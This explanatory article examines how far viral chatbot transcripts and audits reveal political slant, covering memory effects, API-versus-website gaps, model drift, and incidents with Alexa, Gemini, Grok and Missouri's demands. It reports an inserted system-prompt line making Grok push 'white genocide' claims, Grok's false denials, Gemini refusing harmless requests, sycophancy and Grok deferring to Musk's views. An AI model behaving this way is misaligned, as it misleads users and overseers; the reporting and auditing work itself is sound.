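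The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. It repeated each setting because sampling makes ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an answer with memory and an answer without it differ in slant by 0.6 points on average, and that two answers under the same setting differ by 0.5. Then memory accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference. With one answer per setting, the researchers could not have separated the effect of memory from the variation due to sampling.

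Two models from rival companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Memory changed the answers slightly. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary, and the Algorithms+Elections Project warns that the numbers may change.

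The 0.12 figure shows that memory changes the slant of answers, and that change could make an answer more balanced. In one of the project's own examples, the answer given to a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. The project's summary is therefore not quite right to describe the figure as showing that personalised answers contain more partisan slant.

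In the other example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A screenshot of the second answer would look like proof that ChatGPT promotes Democratic candidates.

This answer is consistent with the tiny average. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. Every answer might have moved by 0.08 points, which no reader would notice, or about one answer in 40 might have moved by three points while the rest stayed the same. Both patterns have the same average, but the second would give people many noticeably shifted answers to post on social media. At a rate of 2 in 576, a million requests for voting advice would produce about 3,500 outright recommendations, although with only two cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 400 to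 12,500.

Memory also may not have caused those two recommendations. Both came from answers with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four if recommendations were equally likely with memory on or off. The Michigan answer could partly be due to chance, and the project presumably chose it because it was striking.

The average shift is far smaller than the ones Törnberg and Schimmel produced by opening a prompt with "As a conservative Republican". This is unsurprising, because they stated the user's politics and required a choice between survey options. Most people's chat history only hints at their politics, and ChatGPT could give a balanced answer to the Princeton questions. The Princeton figure may be a little low, because with memory off, ChatGPT could still have used a name or location.

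Memory, then, makes little difference to a typical political question, but it might explain the whole answer in a particular screenshot. Only the user can easily check, by turning memory off and asking again a few times. The same problem arises outside politics. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. If the allegation is true, a stranger who typed the same question might have got much better advice.

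### The app and the API

A critic with a screenshot from the app and a company with a benchmark score from the API may be talking about different products. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, through both the website and the closest matching API. They ran the tests from March to May 2026, asked each question five times, turned off memory and chat history, and sent matching prompts within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The API was also more consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the website.

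Some gaps are much larger than these averages. One benchmark measures sycophancy using posts by people asking whether they behaved badly. Each post has a second version that reverses who was in the wrong, and a model loses points if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than on the website. Someone who tested only the API would have badly underestimated how readily the website version takes the user's side.

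Rankings could also change between the API and the website. On a benchmark of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). None of the nine benchmarks measures political slant, so the 3.4-point figure is little help in estimating how far a political score would move, though it would be surprising if political answers were unaffected.

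Wang and colleagues at Stanford could not work out which part of the website made its results differ from the API's. Adding system prompts that people had extracted and published made the API almost as inconsistent as the website, but it hardly changed the gap in accuracy. Changing the temperature didn't help either. The companies may run different versions of a model on the website and through the API, but the team had no way to check.

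*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference between the ChatGPT website and the API changed direction from one model to another, which makes it harder for researchers to correct for. A model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, for example about vaccines or control of the weather, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half of the conversations went through the API and half through the website, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as on the website. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and the website showed more bad behaviour. Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, so the sizes of these differences are rough estimates.

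In the first five months of its trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, all of which it reached through APIs. Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models and "a developer channel that isn't representative of how most people use AI". It said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". OpenAI made a similar complaint about the API, and added that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

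Google is right that two of the three models Full Fact tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, belonged to an older generation, though Gemini 3.1 Pro made mistakes too. Google's retest has a bigger problem than the original test. Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when fact-checks of these claims were already online, and several models had by then corrected themselves by citing those articles. The retest changed the model, the means of access and the date at once. It is evidence that the website gave good answers once they were easy to look up, but people mostly want to know whether a picture is real on the day it appears.

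Full Fact said it sampled three Gemini models because outsiders can't tell which version the app is using. Google could have settled this by naming the version on its website at the time. Without that information, neither test shows what an ordinary Gemini user would have seen.

### The same name, a year later

Anyone who tries to check an old screenshot may find that the model no longer exists. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a test of bias after exactly a year. In September 2025, four models had played a venture capitalist deciding whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, based on a pitch that varied only in the founder's name and university. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used in the first test. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

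GPT-4.1 gave somewhat different results in 2025 and 2026, even though the prompts were identical to the last character. Founders from elite universities had an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations in the amount they received in 2025, compared with 0.37 in 2026. A preference for French names over white American ones, 0.30 in the first year, had disappeared. No single change passes Facchini's strictest test, which accounts for there being only 36 founder names, but the nine measured effects taken together do differ (p = 0.005). In another run five weeks later, the elite advantage was 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the drop. The comparison is weakened by the 2025 records, which don't include the server's own label for the model that answered.

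This was also a dated version of GPT-4.1, which developers choose because they expect it to stay fixed. Other model names give them less reason to expect that. Kirgis and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 whose API name ends in "latest". In their kind of conversation, it had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A provider can even send requests for one model to another. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It documented the switch, but a casual tester could easily miss it.

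In all 16 of Facchini's runs, across five companies, founders from elite universities did better, but the form of the bias was less stable. DeepSeek's older model mostly gave elite founders more money. Its successor mostly funded them more often, and the gap in funding rates grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who relied on the old report would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts awarded rather than in the funding rates.

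A lean toward prestigious universities found in last year's ChatGPT seems likely to persist in this year's because, as Facchini argues, every company trains on text in which investors reward elite degrees. Political answers may be less stable, because companies come under public pressure to change them. For example, ChatGPT stopped refusing to write about Trump within a few months. An old political result is a reason to run the test again, but it's weak evidence about the current product.

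Open-weight models avoid part of this problem, since a tester can keep a copy, but the software that runs the copy can alter its answers. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models in five programs with random sampling switched off. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's benchmark scores changed by about 0.05 on average in two of the programs, while Gemma's average change was never more than 0.01.

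One reason is that the programs arrange the conversation differently before the model reads it. Another is that computers round the result of each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different total. This usually makes no difference, but if two candidates for the next word are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher. The models in this experiment had only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards. The effect was weaker on tests of social bias than on factual ones. The choice of software is therefore unlikely to explain a large political slant, though it might well explain why a second person gets different wording.

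### What counts as repeating a result

When people say that they could or couldn't repeat a transcript, they may mean the exact words, the tendency or the conclusion. The TikTok video that Curet investigated shows that a repeat can reproduce one of these without the others. In the video, a woman asked Alexa about the purpose of "chemtrails", the aircraft trails that conspiracy theorists take for secret spraying. Alexa answered that there were many goals, "the main one being to reduce the human population of the earth". When Curet asked the same question in April 2022, Alexa answered that the purpose "might be weather control, solar radiation control or testing of various agents".

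Alexa's second answer did not repeat the exact words of the first or the claim about reducing the population. The broader tendency did recur, because Alexa again presented the spraying as real. Neither answer was evidence that governments are spraying people, which is the conclusion viewers were meant to draw. At the time, Alexa drew on various sources, including answers submitted by members of the public. One user had submitted an answer about chemtrails that mentioned sterilisation and mind control.

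Chatbots rarely repeat their exact words, even when they repeat the substance, so matching the wording is a poor test of whether a transcript can be reproduced. Pu and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 three times each, accessing it the same way each time, with web search on. Two answers to the same question shared only about 17% of the web pages they cited between them, but about 62% of the medical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests. If someone posts a screenshot of ChatGPT citing a dubious website on vaccines, others who ask the same question will probably get different websites, but that alone doesn't show whether they would get different advice.

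Repeating one prompt can confirm a tendency in the answers to that prompt, but a conclusion such as "this model favours founders from elite universities" needs different prompts, because it also covers questions nobody has asked yet. In October 2026 Facchini tried six models on six pitches from different industries, and the elite advantage appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. Running the original pitch another 30,000 times could not have shown that the advantage extended to other pitches.

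A screenshot can be genuine even if others can't get the same answer, though people often take that failure as a sign that somebody faked it. Lead Stories' *Alexa Answers Do Not Prove Chemtrails Conspiracy Theory* (2024) describes a video in which Alexa said that the government was spraying aluminium into the sky. When the fact-checkers asked the same two questions, Alexa replied that it didn't know. Amazon then confirmed that the answers in the video were genuine errors, which it had since fixed.

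A failed attempt to reproduce an answer is stronger evidence of forgery when a genuine answer would have been likely to recur. Let *r* be the chance that a genuine answer recurs for testers using their own accounts, at a later date and perhaps with a newer model. If a fake answer would never recur, *n* failures in a row multiply the odds that the screenshot is fake by 1/(1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is 30%, five failures multiply the odds by about six. When *r* is 1%, because the answer was rare or depended on what the chatbot remembered about the user, five failures raise the odds by only about 5%. If the company has already fixed the problem, *r* is zero, and no number of failures changes the odds. A serious accusation of forgery needs other evidence, like the broken code and the wrong model name in the Russian troll message.

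## What was found when viral transcripts were investigated?

Outsiders who re-run a prompt see only more answers. For a few viral transcripts, reporters obtained internal documents or the company explained what had gone wrong, so we can compare people's first guesses with what was learned later. The answers were nearly always genuine, but people's guesses about why the chatbot gave them were correct much less often.

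### Alexa and the 2024 election

On 3 September 2024 a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it could not promote a specific party or candidate. When she asked the same about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". Trump's spokesman Steven Cheung accused Amazon of "BIG TECH ELECTION INTERFERENCE!"

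The woman had used a mirrored pair of questions, which reporters could easily repeat. In Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*, Alexa refuses three times to give reasons to vote for Trump and gives reasons to vote for Harris three times. If Alexa had been equally likely to refuse for either name, six answers would split this way at most one time in 64. Other users posted videos with the same result. The tendency was therefore real, but the reporters found it on the Echo Dot and Echo Pop and not on the Echo Show. On the Echo Show, Alexa answered the Trump question with the date of the 2020 election, and the Harris question by saying that it didn't know who would win in Alaska.

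The fact-checking service VERIFY rated the claim true in KENS 5's *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump*. When VERIFY tested Alexa on 6 September, after Amazon had changed the answers, Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for either candidate. That test alone would have led VERIFY to reject a true claim, but it relied instead on earlier reports and on Amazon's admission of "an error that was quickly fixed".

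Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, didn't wait for an explanation before writing to Amazon's chief executive on 4 September. Graham (2024) wrote that the two responses "suggest that Amazon technology is interfering in the election", citing only the Fox article as evidence. The title of his press release on the committee's website dropped the hedge and stated that Alexa's bias "Is Election Interference". But in the letter he also rightly asked Amazon what had happened.

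A day later, The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) gave part of the answer, drawing on internal documents in which Amazon's engineers tried to work out what had gone wrong. They traced the Harris answer to Info LLM, software that Amazon had added to Alexa in late 2023 to make it more accurate. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, but engineers' notes to each other while fixing a fault are better evidence than a press statement.

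Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* reports an unnamed source's account of a briefing that Amazon gave to House Judiciary Committee staff. According to the source, Amazon's information team writes manual overrides, which are fixed replies that Alexa gives to certain questions regardless of what its other software would produce. The team had written overrides for Trump and Biden but not for Harris, because few people were asking about her. Between 21 July, when Harris entered the race, and 2 September, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video's appearance and added an override within two hours.

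The two accounts are compatible. Info LLM could have generated Alexa's argument for Harris, and there was no override to block it. If both are right, the video compared a reply about Trump written by Amazon employees with a reply about Harris generated by a language model. It could not show that the model preferred Harris, because nobody saw what the model would have written about Trump.

The refusals about Trump don't sound much like a fixed reply, which is awkward for this explanation. Fox's reporters got three different wordings, and in one the assistant also said it couldn't provide information about government policy. The team may have written several versions, or other software may have reworded them. But if the language model produced some of these refusals itself, the missing override explains only part of the difference. Amazon could have checked by switching off the Trump override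 in a test copy and asking about each candidate 100 times.

There is little evidence of a wider lean. In another video, with nearly 3 million views, someone asked Alexa "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?" and it mentioned concerns about his stance on immigration. This could reflect a lean against Trump or just another question that nobody had thought to block. Asking Alexa why not to vote for Harris would help distinguish the two. Alexa had also made errors that favoured Trump. The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* describes one from 2023 and attributes it to Alexa's access to bad sources. In the week of the Harris video, Alexa was still naming Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate, although he had dropped out in August. Errors in several directions suggest a badly maintained product more than a campaign for Harris.

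AllSides (2024) found no evidence that Amazon had intended the bias. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon's Alexa Reportedly Shows Political Preference Error in Trump-Harris Presidential Race Queries* (2024) also labels the incident "Unintentional", but software assigned that label, so it shouldn't count as a second finding. The request figures are more persuasive evidence that the bias was unintended. If they are right, Alexa made the case for Harris at most 225 times in the six weeks before the video, or about five times a day, which would have been a very ineffective way to try to swing an election.

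### Gemini's historical images

Google was more at fault in an earlier case. In February 2024, users of its chatbot Gemini shared pictures it had generated of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Gemini also often blocked requests for pictures of white people, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people.

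Google did not dispute that the images were real. It stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then told staff in a memo that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and called this "completely unacceptable".

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asks for, say, someone walking a dog, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

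The critics were partly right about the cause, because Google's deliberate choice about how Gemini should depict race produced the pictures. Google made that choice because many collections of training images contain mostly white people or show most doctors as men. Raghavan denied that Google wanted inaccurate historical images, which is easy to believe because a picture of a dark-skinned Nazi soldier serves no one's interests. Google intended the general rule but had not written exceptions to it.

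Raghavan's explanation of the refusals, that Gemini was too cautious, is less convincing. Excessive caution alone should have blocked requests for Black, Asian and white people at similar rates, so if Gemini mostly blocked requests for white people, something else must account for the difference. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should fulfil, but he did not report how often Gemini refused it or the same request for a Black veterinarian.

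Some critics saw bias in Gemini's text answers as well as its images. Elon Musk shared a screenshot in which a user asked Gemini "Who has done more harm: libertarians or Stalin?" and it replied that this was difficult to say. The tuning of the image feature can't explain a text answer. By the time of Pichai's memo, Gemini was answering the same question by describing the millions of deaths that Stalin caused. Google may have fixed the answer, as Michigan Public supposed, or the two answers may have differed by chance. In either case, we can't tell whether Gemini was lenient toward Stalin or just reluctant to make any comparison of this kind. Asking whether social democrats or Hitler had done more harm would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

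The pictures were still influencing policy 17 months after Google withdrew the feature, when the newly signed executive order on federal AI purchasing cited images of this kind among its examples.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. Musk, who owns xAI, had for months promoted the claim that violence against some South African farmers amounts to genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics and got one of these replies. Quartz reported a similar exchange with a user who asked about a pitcher's salary. Grok partly answered, then switched to racial violence in South Africa. It apologised when the user objected, but then returned to the subject.

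The usual doubts about transcripts hardly apply here. A question about baseball does not lead anyone towards South Africa. Nor is selection a good explanation, since regenerating an answer about a shortstop a thousand times would not normally produce one about genocide. Reporters at CNBC got similar replies from several accounts, as NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) recounts, so one user's private settings can't have been responsible. (One of CNBC's own prompts did mention white genocide, so it is no evidence that Grok raised the subject unasked.)

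By the next morning xAI had removed nearly all of the replies, and Grok no longer raised the topic unless someone asked. A change that starts and stops this quickly suggests the system prompt, which a company can edit in minutes, rather than training, which takes much longer. In this case the dated transcripts, taken together, were decent evidence of what caused the behavior.

xAI confirmed it that night. Its statement, quoted by Gizmodo, blamed "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders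 could check later versions for themselves.

Grok had meanwhile been giving its own explanations. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) took its headline from one of them. Grok was right that it had received an instruction, which is unsurprising because the instruction was part of its input. But Grok also told CNBC that the likely source "aligns with Elon Musk's influence, given his public statements". A system prompt doesn't show who edited it. Grok inferred this from X posts and news reports, as any reader could have.

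Grok's response to CNBC the next day read, "No, I wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies", including white genocide. xAI had presumably removed the line by then, so it was no longer in Grok's input. xAI contradicted the denial hours later, so Thursday's transcript would have been misleading on its own. Once instructions are removed from a chatbot's input, its report of them is a guess, though the report may be worth something before then.

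We still don't know who changed the prompt or why, and xAI didn't name anyone. By calling the change "unauthorized", xAI cleared its leadership, which it had an obvious interest in doing. But Musk's sympathy for the idea is weak evidence that he ordered the change, since an employee who admired him could have made it without asking. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. At the least, two unauthorized changes in about three months suggest poor control over a prompt that shaped answers for everyone who used Grok on X.

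One inserted line about South Africa is also poor evidence of how Grok would answer questions on other political topics, such as taxes or abortion.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Two months later, a different set of Grok transcripts seemed to implicate Musk directly. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison paid for an account to test this. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and demanding a one-word answer. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", and then answered "Israel".

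Willison's record is a good example of how to publish a transcript. He gave the date, the product, the exact wording, a video and a shared link that included the search results. He admitted that the prompt was "an obvious gotcha question". He also reported a contrary result, in which another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

The search queries are the valuable part of the transcript because, unlike a chatbot's explanation of itself, they record what the software did. It searched for posts by one named person, and Willison could see the results. The final answer, "Israel", is much less informative. It doesn't show that the model favors Israel, or even that it answers consistently, since the other user got the opposite answer.

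Willison knew of two similar examples besides his own, and of the one exception. People had more reason to report a search for Musk's posts than an answer without one, so the evidence supports little more than his word "sometimes". The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* also used "sometimes" in the body, but not in the headline.

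To check whether xAI had instructed Grok to follow Musk, Willison got it to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. The system prompt contained an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. When he changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides, despite the one-word limit. The word "you" therefore seemed to affect the result. Willison guessed that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, connected itself to Musk as the owner of xAI, which built it, and searched for his views. He believed there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

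Four days later, xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", and published the change. Willison's guess came first and rested on evidence others could check, so this account from xAI deserves more trust than the one it gave in May. It doesn't rule out that something in training made Grok more inclined to defer to its owner than another company's model would be, without anyone writing an instruction to that effect.

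xAI's statement also described a second fault, which should worry anyone who tests chatbots after a scandal. Shortly before Grok 4 came out, an earlier version had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had removed a directive from its prompt, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. When users then asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about MechaHitler. Platformer reported that the chatbot was telling people its last name was Hitler. A screenshot of that answer looks like fresh evidence of Nazi sympathies, but by xAI's account the new model was repeating publicity about the old one. Viral transcripts can become part of the input for later ones.

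### Missouri's demand for records

In the Alexa and Grok cases, information about the cause came from leaks, briefings and voluntary statements. In July 2025 the office of Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried to get such information through official letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. It sent them after the Media Research Center had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism.

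Most of the answers were probably genuine and fairly typical. In Bob Matsuoka's repeated trials, most models also ranked Trump at or near the bottom. When the Jewish news agency JTA asked ChatGPT the question, the chatbot cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal (*Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*).

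Bailey wrote to Microsoft that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump "dead last", and that one had refused to answer. But the MRC Free Speech America article cited in the letter's footnote names Copilot as the one that refused. A press release from the Missouri Attorney General's Office also names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the three that put Trump last. Missouri nonetheless demanded all documents explaining why Copilot had ranked Trump last, which it had not done in the only test the letter cited. The office may have used one template for all four companies and inserted each company's product into the same sentence.

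The letters also omitted the best evidence in the test, the reasons the chatbots gave. Meta AI ranked Biden first but said its search results held "no direct information" about his stance on antisemitism. It ranked Trump last partly for "overreach", because he had threatened Harvard's tax exemption over antisemitism on campus. That is poor reasoning whatever one thinks of Trump's record. ChatGPT's reasons, at least as JTA reported them, were about things Trump had said and done. Both chatbots ranked him last in the original test, but their reasons suggest a bigger fault in Meta AI than in ChatGPT.

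The legal theory rests on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer-protection law against false advertising and deception. Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, that the rankings show they aren't neutral, and that Missouri customers are therefore being misled. The state would need to show both a promise of neutrality and an answer that breaks it. The letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement or other statement by the company. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, objects that which president is "best" on anything is a matter of opinion, so no ranking can be false in the way the theory requires.

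The letter also hinted that biased answers might cause Microsoft to lose its "safe harbor", meaning Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for some of what their users post. Brown replies that the protection has never depended on neutrality. It may well not cover text that a company's own chatbot generates. Even then, the company is liable only if the text breaks some other law, and it is not illegal to give an unflattering opinion of a president.

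A more basic objection comes from the First Amendment. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce private companies to punish or suppress views they dislike. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that the same principle applies in Missouri. An attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not threaten enforcement to change how a company's product ranks the president.

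In Bailey's defence, he asked for "voluntary compliance", and two of the four requests in his letter would be sensible from a neutral body. He asked whether the company had ever had a policy of treating people differently for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that its algorithms did so. The second question is especially good because a company could answer yes without having intended to treat anyone differently. But his stated grievance was that chatbots had ranked a particular politician too low, and he included a reminder of the state's power to act. That makes the First Amendment objection hard to answer. Bailey's own state had earlier sued the Biden administration for putting similar pressure on social media companies.

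The letters seem to have produced no public findings. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not comment to Platformer. *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta* (2025), an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the matter as "under deliberation" and shows no step after the letters. Bailey has left the post, and his successor's website keeps the announcement among Bailey's old press releases. So we know no more about why those chatbots ranked Trump last than we did in July 2025. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School suggested to Platformer that such demands can work without a court victory, because they may turn up embarrassing emails or because companies would rather appease officials than fight them.

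In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

### Why people guessed wrong about intent

A chatbot's answers can differ sharply for reasons unrelated to what anyone at the company wanted. Graham and Cheung reasoned about Alexa as if it were an election official who gave a voter five reasons to support Harris and refused to discuss Trump. We would rightly suspect that official of partisanship, because one mind produced both answers. Alexa's answers about Harris and Trump probably came from different parts of the product, with one a fixed reply and the other generated by a language model. Grok's answer about Israel depended on what a search happened to return.

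The companies' explanations need some scepticism as well. We can mostly believe Amazon or Google when it admits that its product gave a bad answer, because the admission is against its interest, but the claim that this was unintentional serves its interest and needs support. For Grok 4 that support is fairly good, because Willison had independently reached the same conclusion. For Alexa, internal documents explain the Harris answer better than the missing override. The explanation for the override rests on one anonymous account of what Amazon told Congress. Google gave a plausible explanation but no figures, and xAI's statement about the May incident blamed someone it did not name.

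Calling a biased answer unintended is also a weaker defence than companies suggest. Alexa's users got a one-sided answer in an election year whether or not anyone planned it. Amazon seems to have accepted this, since at the briefing it apologised and conceded that it "did not meet that bar", referring to its own policy against political bias in Alexa.

### What anecdotes do well

People who work on systematic tests sometimes dismiss viral transcripts as mere anecdotes. These cases show why that would be a mistake.

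One genuine transcript is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Amazon maintained that Alexa has no political opinions, and it had a policy to keep Alexa from favouring a candidate. The video showed that the policy had failed. One transcript was also enough to refute Grok's denial that anyone had programmed it to discuss white genocide. Since xAI had deleted most of Grok's replies by then, users' screenshots were also the main way for the public to see them.

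A mirrored pair of questions can expose unequal treatment that an average hides. Suppose, using Amazon's figures, that Alexa had refused all 14,000 requests for reasons to vote for Trump and answered all 225 about Harris. It would have followed the no-endorsement rule 98.4% of the time, which would probably have pleased an engineer, even though Alexa broke the rule every time someone asked about Harris. Something like this may have happened. According to documents obtained by The Washington Post, Amazon had seen Alexa make fewer errors on political questions after it added Info LLM. A user found the unequal treatment, which the error rate had not shown, by asking Alexa two questions and recording the answers on a phone.

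Transcripts also prompt companies to investigate. Cheung said Amazon would not have caught the error if nobody had pointed it out on social media. As a campaign spokesman he had a political motive for saying so, but the error had gone unfixed for six weeks and up to 225 such answers. It would not have been hard to find, since someone who read 100 randomly chosen requests for reasons to vote for one of the two candidates would have had about an 80% chance of seeing at least one about Harris. After the video, Amazon audited the system and wrote overrides for all candidates, having previously covered only presidential ones. Google paused a whole feature, and xAI opened its prompts to inspection.

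Public outrage is an erratic way to choose what gets fixed, though. Trump and Harris had millions of supporters ready to share a video, far more than a candidate for county sheriff has. The quickest fix may also hide a fault without correcting it. Amazon's override stopped Alexa from making the case for Harris, but it also kept outsiders from finding out what the underlying language model would have written about either candidate.

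## What do systematic tests of political slant find?

Most viral transcripts concern one or two politicians. Researchers test whether a chatbot favours one side in general by asking it a fixed list of questions on many topics and scoring every answer by the same method. Academics, a newspaper and two AI companies have published such tests since early 2025. Most of the tests that measure the direction of slant find that chatbots lean left on contested American issues, but their results differ on how far and on which chatbots are most slanted.

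### Americans rate the answers

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth asked the public to judge the political slant of chatbots' answers. They gave 24 models from eight companies 30 open-ended political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, as Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Then 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, making 180,126 judgments in all, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

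On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, followed by those of Musk's xAI. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did. We would expect this if people call answers biased when they disagree with them, so the Republican ratings are hard to interpret on their own. The Democratic ratings are better evidence, because Democrats also saw most companies' models as slanted towards their own side and had no obvious reason to complain about that.

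One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because an execution allows no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and said there was no consensus. People generally saw answers like this as less slanted and trusted them more.

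One weakness of the method, which Hall acknowledges, is that how slanted an answer looks doesn't show whether it is correct. Raters also won't notice when an answer omits an argument they have never heard of.

The team repeated the test on newer models in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that people saw every major model except Gemini as left-leaning, and Grok as the most left-leaning. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the unslanted answers best. These results don't explain why the models answer as they do. The three researchers say in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they set out to measure how the models look to users and did not assess companies' motives.

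### The Washington Post's 80%

In June 2026 The Washington Post put a similar set of 30 questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. GPT-5.5, then the main model in the free ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. The figure was 50% for Gab's conservative chatbot Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

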